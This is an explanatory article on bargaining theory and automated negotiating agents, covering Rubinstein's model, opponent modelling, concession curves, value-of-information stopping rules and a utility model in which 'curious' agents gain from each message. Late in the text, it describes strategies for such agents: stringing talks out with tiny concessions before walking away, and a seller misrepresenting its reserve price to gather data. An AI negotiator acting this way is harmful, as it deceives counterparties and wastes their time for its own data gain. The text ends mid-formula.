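# Negotiating agents that value information, and their incentive to prolong talks

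## Bargaining between agents that care only about the price

Bargaining theory studies how two parties who would both gain from a deal settle its terms. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have also built software agents that bargain for their owners. Suppose a buyer's agent receives an offer well below the most the buyer would pay, but keeps asking the seller questions instead of accepting. It may be trying to get a lower price, or it may value the answers even if no deal follows. Most of the theory assumes that an agent wants only a good price, so judging whether the extra questions are odd means comparing them with what that kind of agent would do.

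### A buyer at 20 and a seller at 10

Suppose a buyer values a good at 20 and a seller will not sell it for less than 10. These are their reserve prices, the worst prices each would accept rather than leave without a deal. Any price between 10 and 20 makes both better off. The total gain from a deal, called the surplus and written S, is 20 − 10 = 10. The price only determines how they split it. At a price of 14, the buyer gains 6 and the seller gains 4.

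The two agents bargain by alternating offers. One names a price. The other can end the talks by accepting it or by leaving without a trade, or it can reject the price and make the next offer. One offer and the reply to it make up a round.

A price-only agent is an agent whose utility is its gain on the price. For the buyer,

u = 20 − price,

and for the seller it is the price minus 10; both get zero if the talks fail. This is still the standard assumption. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, score language-model negotiators by it, and so do Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, who add a penalty of minus infinity for any price beyond the reserve price, so that buying at 21 counts as a broken rule and not as a small loss. Buron, Ductor and Guessoum (2018), in *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining*, call the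 same agent "uncurious", to set it apart from agents whose utility also depends on the messages exchanged.

Because the formula is a straight line, every unit of money counts the same, so the agent is risk-neutral. A certain price of 15 gives the buyer 5. An even chance of paying 12 or 18 gives it 8 or 2, which is also 5 on average, so the buyer is indifferent between the two. A buyer whose utility was the square root of its gain would prefer the certain 15 (2.24 against an average of 2.12). Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains that when talks may break down by accident, the more risk-averse side is more eager to remove that risk, which lets the other side get better terms.

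### Discounting and Rubinstein's result

The formula has no term for the talks themselves. If delay carried no penalty, a buyer who paid 14 after forty rounds would be as well off as one who paid 14 at once. Muthoo points out that each side could then keep repeating its favourite price with no reason to give way.

Economists usually represent the loss from delay with a discount factor, δ, which is the fraction of its value that a gain keeps if it comes one round later. With δ = 0.9, a gain of 5 is worth 4.50 after one round and 4.05 after two. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) note in their survey of the field, *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, that a discount factor of δ has the same effect on utility as a chance of 1 − δ, here one in ten, that the opponent walks away in any given round.

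Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out what two rational players do when they can alternate offers indefinitely and each knows everything about the other. His solution requires each side's strategy to be its best reply at every point the talks could reach, including points they never do reach. Without that requirement, almost any split could be an equilibrium. For example, the buyer could announce that it will never pay more than 11, and if the seller believed this, the price would be 11. But the buyer would do better to abandon this threat if the seller asked for 11.50. Accepting would gain it 8.50, while holding out for 11 would gain it 9 a round later, which is worth only 8.10 today.

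The split that survives is easy to derive when both sides have the same discount factor. Call x the gain of whichever side is making the offer. The talks have no final round, so the game looks the same each time a new offer is due, and x does not change from round to round. A responder who rejects becomes the proposer one round later and then gets x, which is worth δx today. It therefore accepts any offer that leaves it at least δx. The proposer has no reason to give more than that, and keeps the rest:

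x = S − δx, and so x = S/(1 + δ).

With S = 10 and δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 10/1.9 = 5.26 and the other side gets 4.74. The price is 14.74 if the buyer makes the first offer and 15.26 if the seller does.

No other split is possible in an equilibrium of this kind. Let M be the most, and m the least, that a proposer gets in any such equilibrium. A responder always accepts an offer above δM, so m is at least S − δM. It never accepts an offer below δm, so M is at most S − δm. Subtracting the first bound from the second gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m), and since δ is below 1, M and m must be equal.

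In this model, agents that care only about the price agree in the first round, because they gain nothing from a second round or from asking questions. Suppose the buyer opened with an offer that the seller was sure to reject. The buyer would then be the responder in round two and gain 4.74, worth 4.26 today. That is 1 less than the 5.26 it could have had immediately, because a round of delay destroys a tenth of the surplus.

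Patience still affects the price, although the agents agree in the first round. When their discount factors differ, the proposer gets S(1 − δ_other)/(1 − δ_buyer × δ_seller). If the buyer's δ rises to 0.95 and the seller's stays at 0.9, a buyer who proposes first gets 6.90 and pays 13.10. The effect is stronger when each round instead costs a fixed sum. Rubinstein proved that a first proposer with the lower cost then gets the whole surplus. If a round costs the buyer 0.10 and the seller 0.20, the buyer offers 10 and the seller accepts.

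The price also depends on what each party can get elsewhere or while the talks continue. Muthoo uses the sale of a house as an example. The owner's outside option is a fixed offer from somebody else, which would end the talks for good if she took it. Her inside option is the use of the house during the talks. Suppose the seller in the running example holds a standing offer of 14 from a third party. Leaving would gain it 4, less than the 4.74 it gets from the buyer's opening offer, so the threat to leave is not credible and the price stays at 14.74. If the standing offer is 16, the threat is credible and the buyer has to match it. An inside option can affect the price without reaching such a threshold, provided that neither side has an attractive outside option. It reduces the loss from waiting and so acts much like patience. Both options are worth zero to the price-only agents considered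 here.

### Why actual talks last longer

Real bargainers often do not settle in the first round. In a 2020 paper, Matthew Backus and colleagues studied more than 25 million listings on eBay's Best Offer platform, where buyers and sellers alternate offers. About a third of the interactions ended in immediate agreement, and most of the rest ended in a later deal or no deal.

The main reason is private information. Rubinstein's players know each other's reserve prices and discount factors, but real negotiators rarely do. The negotiators that Bergemann and colleagues study do not even know whether any price would suit both sides. Asking does not help much, because a buyer whose reserve price is 20 gains by claiming it is 12.

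A seller can use delay to tell the two buyers apart when it cannot rely on what they say. Suppose the seller makes the offers and does not know whether the buyer values the good at 20 or 12. It can ask for 12.80 now and 12 in the next round. A buyer at 20 gains 7.20 by paying now. Waiting would gain it 8, which is worth 7.20 today, so it is just willing to pay now. A buyer at 12 would lose 0.80 by paying now, so it waits. The seller therefore makes 2.80 if it sells in the first round, or 2 if it sells in the second, which is worth 1.80 today. Asking for 12 at once would earn it a certain 2. The slower plan earns more on average if the chance of a buyer at 20 is, in the seller's estimate, above one in five, but it wastes a round whenever the buyer is at 12.

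Muthoo explains strikes the same way. A union cannot see whether a firm's revenue is high, and a firm with high revenue would deny it. But such a firm loses more from a stoppage and would rather pay, so a firm's willingness to endure a strike is good evidence that its revenue is low. He adds that opening the firm's accounts to the union could convey the same information more cheaply.

A player's patience can also be private information. In Rubinstein's *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985), one player does not know which of two types the other is, and the equilibrium depends on that player's initial belief. Some waste is probably unavoidable. Bergemann and colleagues cite Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem that, when reserve prices are private, no trading procedure can capture every gain from trade if it must also leave both sides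 willing to take part, give them no reason to lie and need no outside money.

Delay also has causes other than private information. Negotiators sometimes commit to a position before talks begin, as when a government promises its voters a hard line, and Muthoo shows how two such commitments can produce a stalemate. Delay can even occur between fully informed and fully rational players. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the two sides play a further game in every period without agreement, with payoffs that depend on what both do. If the players are patient enough, some of these models have equilibria with delay, and its length depends on the payoffs in that game and not on the discount factor. Some bargaining behavior on eBay fits none of the existing theories. Backus and colleagues found that bargainers there answer concessions with concessions and like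 to split the difference between the last two offers, which the researchers attribute to social norms.

### Opponent models and the concession curve

If reserve prices are private, an agent that can estimate the other side's has an advantage. An estimate of the other side's reserve price, preferences or strategy is called an opponent model, and agents build it mostly from the offers exchanged. Baarslag and colleagues observe that people may exchange as few as ten bids in a session, while software agents may exchange thousands in under a minute, which gives a program a good deal of data to learn from.

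The most common probabilistic method is Bayesian updating. Suppose the buyer thinks the seller's reserve price is equally likely to be 10 or 14, and expects a large concession in 60% of rounds if it is 10 and in 20% if it is 14. After one large concession, the probability that the reserve price is 10 rises to (0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75. After a second, it rises to 0.90. The method requires estimates like the 60% and 20% used here, and Baarslag and colleagues count the difficulty of setting them among its weaknesses.

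Zhang and colleagues had 13 language-model agents bargain against a simulated opponent with known settings, so they could measure the error in each agent's stated beliefs about the opponent's reserve price, urgency and stance. Nearly all the leading models closed deals when a deal was possible. They differed much more in the accuracy of their beliefs and the surplus they won.

An agent that cannot compute an optimal offer still has to make one. In 1998 Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, proposed a set of simple rules for this, with a British Telecom process for quoting network services as their test case. Some of the rules imitate the opponent's last moves. The best known depends on time alone:

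offer(t) = first offer + (reserve price − first offer) · (t/T)^α

Here t is the number of rounds that have passed and T is the last round in which the agent will bargain. The exponent α, which sets the shape of the curve, is written as 1/ψ in *An agenda-based framework for multi-issue negotiation* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2004). When α is above 1, the agent makes most of its concessions late, a tactic called Boulware. When α is below 1, it makes most of them early and is called a Conceder. When α is 1, it concedes by the same amount each round. The agents in that paper accept an offer once it is at least as good for them as the one they were about to make.

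For a buyer who opens at 8, with T = 10 and α = 2, the path is:

| Round (t) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 8.00 | 8.12 | 8.48 | 9.08 | 9.92 | 11.00 | 12.32 | 13.88 | 15.68 | 17.72 | 20.00 |

Halfway to the deadline, this buyer has covered a quarter of the distance to its reserve price. With α = 1 its offer would be 14, and with α = 0.5 it would be 16.49. If the seller mirrors the buyer's path, opening at 22 and falling to 10, the two paths cross at 15, between rounds seven and eight. If both use α = 0.5, the paths also cross at 15, but between rounds three and four. Fatima and colleagues show the same result for extreme versions of the two tactics. Two stubborn agents reach the same price as two soft ones, but the stubborn pair agrees close to the deadline and the soft pair near the start.

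A curve like this is easy for an agent to follow and easy for its opponent to work out. Suppose the seller knows the formula and knows that T is 10. The buyer's offer has risen by 0.12 after one round and by 0.48 after two. The ratio of these rises is 4, which equals 2^α, so α is 2. The first rise is therefore (1/10)², or one hundredth, of the distance from 8 to the buyer's reserve price, so the reserve price is 20. The seller has worked this out from three offers, all too low for it to accept. In practice, an agent doesn't know its opponent's formula or deadline, so it fits the curve by regression and gets a less precise answer.

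As long as the buyer sticks to its curve, the seller does best to stall until round ten and sell at 20. Even with δ = 0.9, that gain of 10 is worth 3.49 at the outset, compared with 2.99 for selling a round earlier. An agent that cares only about the price may well pass up acceptable offers and prolong the talks, so a long negotiation is not in itself evidence that either side values the talk.

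## What it means for a negotiator to value information

Any bargainer who is unsure about the other side has some use for information. Even a buyer that cares only about price would benefit from learning the seller's reserve price, because it could then offer exactly that. So before calling an agent information-seeking, we need to know why it wants information. It also matters how the agent measures information. An agent that counts messages can assign a completely different value to the same conversation than one that estimates how much its next offer will improve.

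### What the information is for

A buyer that asks questions only to get a better price in the current deal is still a price-only agent. The answers are worth nothing to it if the talks fail.

Information can also help in later deals. Suppose the buyer will buy from the same seller four times, values the good at 20 each time, and makes one final offer per purchase. The seller's reserve price is 8 or 12, with equal chance, and never changes. An offer of 12 always succeeds and gains 8, or 32 over the four purchases. An offer of 8 gains 12 or nothing, which is 6 on average, so it is the worse offer for a single purchase. But the seller's reply to it reveals the reserve price. In each later purchase the buyer can then gain 12 from a seller at 8 and 8 from a seller at 12, which averages 10. Starting with 8 therefore earns 6 + 30 = 36. Someone who saw only the first purchase would think that the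 buyer had risked a safe gain for nothing. (This assumes that the seller accepts any price that covers its reserve price. A seller at 8 that foresaw the later purchases might refuse 8 in order to pass for a seller at 12.)

Buron and colleagues describe a "curious" agent that collects its opponent's proposals to improve its opponent model for future negotiations, so it gains even if the present talks fail. However, their utility function doesn't include future negotiations. It counts the collected information as a direct gain alongside the price, and the same function could describe an agent that enjoyed learning for its own sake. This simplification does little harm if later deals are certain, but the two kinds of agent behave differently if they are not. An agent that wants information for later use loses interest in collecting it on learning that this is its last deal, while an agent that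 values information for its own sake continues to collect it.

Both count as information-seeking agents because both gain from what they learn, whether or not the talks end in a deal. An observer who sees only one negotiation may be unable to tell them apart.

### Messages, uncertainty and better decisions

The simplest measure of information is the number of messages received. A message-counting agent doesn't even need an opponent model to apply it.

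Information theory measures the fall in uncertainty instead. It expresses uncertainty as entropy,

H = −Σ p · log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possibilities and p is the probability of each. An even chance between two reserve prices has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The information in a message is the fall in entropy that it produces on average.

The value of information is a measure from decision theory, which Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard developed in the 1960s:

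value of information = expected gain from the best action after the message − expected gain from the best action now.

In a single purchase from the same seller, the buyer's best offer without information is 12, which gains it 8. If it knew the reserve price, it would offer 8 to one kind of seller and 12 to the other, and gain 10 on average. Full information is therefore worth 2, and no set of messages about the reserve price can be worth more to this buyer.

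Now suppose the buyer can only get a hint, perhaps from a market report, that is right 75% of the time. Let p be the probability that the reserve price is 8. An offer of 8 gains 12p on average and an offer of 12 gains 8, so the lower offer is better when p is above two thirds. A hint of 8 raises p to 0.75, so the buyer offers 8 and expects to gain 9. A hint of 12 lowers p to 0.25, so the buyer offers 12 and gains 8. The two hints are equally likely, so the buyer gains 8.5 on average. Without a hint the buyer would gain 8, so the hint is worth 0.5.

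A second hint of the same quality, from an independent source, is worth a little less. With probability 0.3125, both hints point to 8, p is 0.9, and the buyer expects to gain 10.8. In every other case p is one half or lower, and the buyer gains 8. The average is 8.875, so the second hint adds 0.375. Receiving the first hint again would add nothing, because p would not change.

| What the buyer receives | Messages | Fall in entropy (bits) | Value of information |
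|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the reserve price | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| A hint that is right 75% of the time | 1 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| A second, independent hint of that kind | 1 | 0.14 | 0.375 |
| The first hint again | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A hint that is right 60% of the time | 1 | 0.03 | 0 |

An agent that counts messages gives every row of the table the same value. Entropy reduction also differs from value in the last row, where the hint slightly reduces the buyer's uncertainty but doesn't change its offer. A hint that is right 60% of the time raises p to 0.6 at most, which is below two thirds, so the buyer offers 12 whichever hint it receives.

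This difference affects how many questions an agent asks. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a language-model assistant that asks a user to clarify an ambiguous request only if the expected improvement in its answer justifies the trouble. They compared it with two versions that used uncertainty to choose questions or decide when to stop. Using GPT-5.4-mini, those versions gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The value-of-information assistant also asked less when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, because a correction is informative too. An offer in bargaining likewise both proposes a deal and yields information, as it did for the buyer who tried 8 in the first of four purchases.

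### Negotiators built on information theory

Entropy does have the practical advantage that an agent can calculate it without knowing what the information is good for. Debenham and Simoff (2006), in *A Foundation for Informed Negotiation*, designed an agent that does not need a utility function. For every possible deal, it estimates the probability that the opponent would accept and the probability that the deal will prove acceptable to itself. Where it lacks evidence, it uses the highest-entropy distribution that fits what it knows, to avoid assuming more than it has to.

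Suppose such an agent is selling, and the buyer has refused a price of 18 and offered 10. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the buyer would now accept 18 and a 90% chance that the buyer would accept 10, the method interpolates linearly and estimates a 50% chance for 14. The agent becomes less certain of these beliefs as time passes, so hearing the same refusal again two days later can be informative. In the example above, a repeated hint was worthless only because the reserve price could not change.

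In *The LOGIC Negotiation Model* (Sierra and Debenham, 2007), an information-seeking agent scores each dialogue by both the fall in entropy and the gain in utility, rather than by the number of messages. It records both scores under five headings (legitimacy, options, goals, independence and commitments). The paper uses the remark "Today is Tuesday" to explain why it needs both measures. An agent can always calculate how much the remark reduces its uncertainty, but it may have no sensible way to assign the remark a utility. The agent uses the scores to manage a long relationship with a partner, for instance by revealing about as much as it learns.

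### Filler, random answers and full disclosure

The differences between the measures are plain when a seller answers every question with pleasantries. A buyer that measures information by counting messages gains from each reply and could continue indefinitely, while the replies are worthless to a buyer that only wants a better price. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows more generally that asking a question has no positive information value if the answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, the value of its later actions, or what it has authority to do.

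Whether filler counts as information is less clear under entropy, because it depends on what the agent keeps beliefs about. Pleasantries don't change the uncertainty of a buyer that tracks only the seller's reserve price, but if the buyer also keeps beliefs about the weather in the seller's town, a remark about rain counts as information. An agent that measures information by entropy therefore needs a list of things to be certain about, and a sensible list depends on the decisions it has to make.

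A seller may also answer at random. If the buyer knows this, it ignores the answers, which have no value and leave entropy unchanged. But if it wrongly believes they are right 75% of the time, it calculates that the first answer removes 0.19 bits of uncertainty and is worth 0.5. In fact, the buyer now offers 8 half the time, which gains 6 on average, and 12 the other half, which gains 8. Its average gain falls to 7, which is 1 less than if it had never asked. It would also be slow to notice the mistake, because two independent answers agree 62.5% of the time if each is right 75% of the time, and 50% of the time if they are random.

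Real sellers are more likely to lie than to answer at random, and if both kinds of seller say 12, the buyer learns nothing from the answer. The hints in the table were valuable because they came from a source with no stake in the price.

At the other extreme, a seller proves its reserve price in the first message, perhaps by opening its accounts. A buyer that values information learns everything worth knowing about the price at once and makes its offer. A buyer that counts messages values this one the same as a line of pleasantries. It would rather receive the same facts over ten messages, and it still wants more messages after the disclosure.

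Buron and colleagues define a curious agent in a way that avoids this result. The agent ranks sequences of proposals by how much information it thinks they carry, so it could rank one revealing proposal above a hundred uninformative ones. They later add an assumption, for one of their theorems, that information grows with the number of messages.

### When to stop asking

An agent that can put a value on a question can decide whether it is worth asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for doing this with a language-model assistant. At each turn, the assistant scores every question it is considering by subtracting a penalty for asking from the question's value. It asks the highest-scoring question if the score is positive, and otherwise it acts. Across tasks that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, this rule matched or beat the best-tuned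 alternatives, such as asking a fixed number of questions, in 18 of 20 conditions.

Suppose that the buyer can purchase independent hints, each correct 75% of the time, for 0.20 each. The first is worth 0.50, so the buyer purchases it. If the hint is 12, another could not raise p above one half, so the buyer stops and offers 12. If the hint is 8, the next one is worth 0.75, because it will either strengthen the case for offering 8 or keep the buyer from making a bad offer. After two hints of 8, a third could not lower p below 0.75, so the buyer stops and offers 8. After one hint of 8 and one of 12, p is back to one half and the buyer purchases another. On average, the buyer purchases 1.8 hints and gains 8.71 after paying for them, compared with 8 if it purchases none.

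Getting information can also take time. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting a round for full information is worthwhile, since 0.9 × 10 = 9 is more than 8, but waiting a round for a single 75% hint is not, since 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65.

*The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) brought this kind of rule to bargaining, applying it to questions the agent could ask its own user. In the paper's example, an agent sells energy to a neighbour on behalf of a user named Alice. It can offer part of her battery now, which has a known utility to her, or some energy in 15 minutes, which has a utility between 0.5 and 1. It plans to make both offers, the later delivery first because its average utility, 0.75, is higher. Before making any offer, it could ask Alice whether the later delivery is worth more than 0.75 to her. If she says no, the agent's estimate of that delivery's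 utility drops to 0.625.

If the battery offer is worth 0.6, the agent should propose the later delivery first whatever the answer, so the question is worth nothing. If the battery offer is worth 0.7, a "no" means the agent should propose the battery offer first, which gains 0.075, but only if the neighbour would have accepted both offers. With a 50% chance of a "no" and an independent 80% chance that the neighbour accepts each offer, the question is worth 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.075 = 0.024. The agent should ask if doing so lowers its utility by less than that.

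Mohammad and Nakadai (2019), in *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation*, proved the general result that a question about a possible deal is worth exactly zero if neither answer changes that deal's place in the planned sequence of offers. The agent expects the answer to leave its estimate of the deal's utility unchanged on average, so if its plan also stays the same, its expected gain does too.

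Baarslag and Kaisers tested their agent in three simulated scenarios, with 258 possible questions and ten rounds to reach a deal. At every cost per question, it did better than agents that asked a fixed number of questions chosen to halve the remaining uncertainty. It asked fewer questions as the cost rose, and its advantage over an agent that asked nothing was significant as long as a question cost less than 6% of the highest attainable utility. But the simulated user always answered truthfully, and the opponent made no offers. A rule for questioning the opponent would have to account for lies and for what the questions reveal about the agent asking them. Debenham and Simoff think a bargainer cannot force its opponent to reveal information without revealing some of its own.

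The rule also accounts for only the next question, which can make the buyer stop too soon. After a hint of 12, one more hint is worth nothing to the buyer, but two more are worth 0.19 together, because if both are 8, p rises to 0.75. At 0.05 a hint, the buyer should continue, but under the rule it stops. Baarslag and Kaisers accept this weakness because planning for every possible series of questions takes too much computation.

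Pandora's rule, a stopping rule that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979, avoids the problem in some cases by giving each unknown option a threshold. Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, used it to decide how much to ask a user at each stage of the talks. Sofer, Sarne and Hassidim, in *Negotiation in Exploration-based Environment*, applied it to a negotiation about the search for information. In one of their examples, a firm bargains with a headhunter over which candidates to interview and for what fee.

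Suppose that a candidate is equally likely to be worth 100 or 10 to the firm, and that an interview costs 1. The candidate's threshold is the value of the best candidate so far at which the expected gain from the interview equals its cost. Here it is 98, because an even chance of gaining 2 is worth 1. The firm interviews the candidate with the highest threshold first, and stops once the best candidate found is worth more than every remaining threshold. Sofer and colleagues show that this rule can fail when a deadline leaves no time to interview everyone. In their example with three options and time for two, following the thresholds yields 90 on average before costs, while a better plan yields 98.3.

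In this model, valuing information can give negotiators a reason to settle quickly, because talks and interviews share the same deadline and a rejected offer can use up the time for an interview. Suppose one candidate is worth 8 for certain and another is equally likely to be worth 5 or 10. The firm expects 9 if it has time to interview both and 8 if it has time for only one. Both sides know this, and in equilibrium the responder accepts the first offer.

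Under all these rules, the agent stops because the value of further information runs out. Everything the buyer could learn about the reserve price is worth 2, so at 0.20 a hint the buyer can never gain by planning to buy more than ten hints on average. Uncertainty also runs out, because there is only 1 bit to remove. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses this fact to derive a stopping rule for a robot that asks people about their preferences. The robot stops when even its best question would yield too little information to justify asking it. Applying such a rule requires somebody to decide how much a bit is worth, and no single rate is right. In the table above, proof of the reserve price is worth 2 per bit, the first 75% hint is worth about 2.65 per bit, and the 60% hint is worth nothing.

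A value based on the number of messages has no such limit. If each message brings the agent a benefit of 0.30 and a penalty of 0.20, the hundredth adds the same net 0.10 as the first, whatever it contains. Only a deadline, a cap on messages or the other side's departure will end the exchange. If the penalty is 0.40, the agent never starts. A formula in which each message adds less than the one before, such as a logarithm, does produce a stopping point, but that point depends on how many messages have arrived, not on whether the agent has learned anything.

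Even an agent that recognises worthless messages may fail to stop. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave language-model agents a search tool that returned irrelevant paragraphs. The agents judged the results useless 97 to 100% of the time, but most of them kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 received five useless results in a row on 284 questions. It chose to answer only one of these, although it got 114 right when the researchers made it answer at that point. Smaller models tended to answer at the last step when told how many steps they had, and doubling the limit from eight steps to sixteen moved their answers to the sixteenth. A written stopping rule worked only in part. The models did not all stop on the evidence until the surrounding software forced them to answer after five useless results.

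## A model in which utility rises with the number of messages

The agent in Sierra and Debenham's LOGIC model keeps separate scores for information and utility. In 2016, Buron and colleagues instead combined price and information in a single utility function, and proposed three protocol changes meant to discourage agents from talking just to gain information. The function measures both price and information in money, so it assigns a monetary value to every message.

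### What the three types prefer

In the model, a buyer and a seller take turns making offers. Each offer must be better for the other side than the proposer's previous one, so the buyer can only raise its offer and the seller can only lower its offer. An agent's utility depends on the final price (or the failure of the talks) and on two lists, the buyer's offers and the seller's offers.

Buron and colleagues define three types of agent by how they rank pairs of negotiations:

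| Name in the paper | Equivalent term | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurious | Price-only agent | Prefers the better price, whatever the messages |
| Curious | Information-seeking agent | At the same price, prefers the talks in which the other side's proposals carried more information |
| Secretive | Secretive agent | At the same price, prefers the talks in which its own proposals carried less information |

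An agent can also be both curious and secretive. If such an agent learns more in one negotiation than in another but also reveals more, the definition doesn't rank the two negotiations. The paper suggests treating the agent at each step as whichever simple type fits its main concern.

These definitions only compare talks that end at the same price, so they don't determine whether a curious buyer would rather pay 14 after ten proposals from the seller or 15 after twenty. They also allow an uncurious agent to be risk-averse, since a buyer whose utility is the square root of its gain still prefers a lower price to a higher one. The researchers needed a specific formula to run simulations.

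### The formula

Let R be the buyer's initial reserve price and k the number of proposals the buyer has made. Its utility is

u = R·Δ − price, if the talks end in a deal,

u = R·(Δ − 1), if they fail.

The factor Δ depends on the type:

- For a price-only agent, Δ = 1.
- For a message-counting agent, Δ = log_n(n + k).
- For a secretive agent, Δ = 1/log_n(n + k).

All three types start out alike, because Δ is 1 when k is 0. The price-only agent's utility stays at R − price for a deal and zero for a failure. Each proposal raises the message-counting agent's utility for both outcomes and lowers the secretive agent's.

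The base of the logarithm, n, sets how fast Δ changes, and the paper gives no value for it. With R = 20 and n = 10, a message-counting buyer that has made ten proposals has a Δ of log₁₀ 20, or 1.30. A deal is then worth 26.0 minus the price, and walking away is worth 6.0.

The price at which a deal gives zero utility has therefore risen from 20 to 26.0. Buron and colleagues call this the agent's reserve price at step k. For a price-only agent, it is the highest price the agent would pay rather than leave, because leaving gives it zero utility. A message-counting agent gets more than zero by leaving, so "zero-utility price" is a safer name in its case.

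| Buyer's proposals (k) | 0 | 10 | 33 | 90 | 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message-counting: zero-utility price | 20.00 | 26.02 | 32.67 | 40.00 | 60.00 |
| Message-counting: utility of leaving | 0.00 | 6.02 | 12.67 | 20.00 | 40.00 |
| Message-counting: gain from the next message | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Secretive: zero-utility price | 20.00 | 15.37 | 12.24 | 10.00 | 6.67 |
| Secretive: utility of leaving | 0.00 | −4.63 | −7.76 | −10.00 | −13.33 |

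After 90 proposals, the message-counting buyer gets a utility of 20 even if the talks fail. A buyer that cares only about price would get that much only if the good were free. For a secretive buyer, the price at which a deal gives zero utility has by then fallen to 10, the lowest price the seller would accept, so no deal can give it a positive utility.

These figures depend heavily on n. Failed talks become worth as much as a free good when log_n(n + k) reaches 2, which happens after k = n(n − 1) proposals. That is 2 proposals if n is 2, 90 if n is 10 and 9,900 if n is 100. The paper doesn't report the value of n that the researchers used, so readers can't tell how strong a motive the curious agents had to prolong talks.

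The formula also multiplies the information term by R, so a buyer who values the good at 200 gains ten times as much from each message as a buyer who values it at 20. This fits poorly with the paper's introduction, which describes agents that only pretend to want the good while they collect data. Such an agent has an R of zero, so under the formula it gains nothing from messages and has no reason to talk.

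Another oddity is that the definition of a curious buyer refers to the seller's proposals, while the formula counts the buyer's own. This hardly matters when the two sides take turns, since the counts can differ by at most one. The paper omits the seller's formula and describes it as similar, but it can't mirror the buyer's exactly. If the seller's utility were price − R·Δ and Δ rose with each message, as the buyer's does, a curious seller would lose from each message. The seller's Δ therefore has to fall instead.

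### What one more message is worth

The gain from the next message is

R·log_n((n + k + 1)/(n + k)).

The buyer's utility gain from one more message is 0.42 after ten proposals and 0.09 after ninety. The gain keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the total has no upper limit. The formula contains no discount factor and no penalty for sending a message, so a buyer that values the number of messages never has a reason of its own to stop.

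Now suppose each message costs the buyer 0.20. The 33rd message is worth 0.204 and the 34th just under 0.20, so the buyer stops at 33, having collected information worth 12.67 and spent 6.60. At a cost of 0.10 it would stop at 77, and at 0.01, perhaps a more realistic figure for a program, at about 860. The stopping point also depends on n. At a cost of 0.20, a buyer with n = 2 sends 142 messages, while a buyer with n = 100 sends none, because even its first message is worth only 0.04.

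A price-only agent can also have a reason to make another offer, since each offer is another chance of a deal. Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues worked out how many offers such an agent should plan when offers are costly, in *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains*. The agent keeps adding the offer that raises its expected payoff the most, and stops when the best addition would cost more than it brings. It then makes the offers in order from best to worst for itself. They proved that this procedure finds the best plan if each extra offer costs at least as much as the one before.

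Suppose a price-only buyer thinks that the chance of acceptance rises evenly from zero at a price of 10 to certainty at 20, and that a refusal of one price doesn't change the chances for the others. If it can make one offer, it should offer 15, for an average gain of 2.50. If it can make two, it should try 13.75 and then 15, for an average gain of 3.91, so the second offer adds 1.41. The ninth adds 0.23 and the tenth 0.19. At a cost of 0.20 per offer, the price-only buyer therefore plans nine offers, while the message-counting buyer makes 33 offers for the sake of the messages alone.

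If making offers doesn't reduce a buyer's payoff, the price-only buyer also has no reason to stop early, but it can gain at most the surplus of 10. The message-counting buyer has gained 20 after 90 proposals.

A logarithm is a reasonable choice for some kinds of learning. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, studied how much information the past of a series of observations gives about its future. This quantity grows with the logarithm of the observation time if an observer can learn a model with a fixed number of parameters from the series. *Predictive Information* gives it as (K/2)·ln N for K unknown parameters and N observations. For a buyer that fits a concession curve with three unknown settings to noisy offers, going from 10 observations to 100 would add about 5 bits, as would going from 100 to 1,000.

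But Bialek and colleagues also found that the quantity levels off for some series and grows faster than a logarithm for others, which require a model with infinitely many parameters. The formula of Buron and colleagues uses the same curve in every case. It also assigns a fixed value to each tenfold increase in n + k, although a bargainer gains little from knowing a reserve price to a hundredth of a cent rather than to the nearest cent.

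### Conceding slowly and leaving late

Buron and colleagues write that a good strategy for a curious agent is to make the talks last as long as possible and then reject the deal. The rule that every proposal must improve on the last one doesn't prevent this, because the improvement can be tiny. A buyer that opens at 8 and adds one cent each time offers only 8.89 in its 90th proposal, still below anything the seller would accept. If the seller hasn't left, the buyer can then walk away with a utility of 20. Whole-cent prices would in principle limit the length of the talks, but the buyer could make 1,201 proposals before it passed 20.

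The researchers think curious agents also have more bargaining power because they can gain from failed talks. These agents can hold out for a very good price, while a secretive opponent loses from every failure. The second trick the researchers mention is for a curious seller to pretend its reserve price is much higher than it is. If the buyer agrees to the inflated price, the seller gets an excellent deal, and if not, it has still collected information.

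### The simulation

The simulated agents didn't work out a best strategy. Each followed a concession curve adapted from Faratin and colleagues:

offer = γ + (κ + (1 − κ)·(k/k_max)^(1/β)) · (R − γ)

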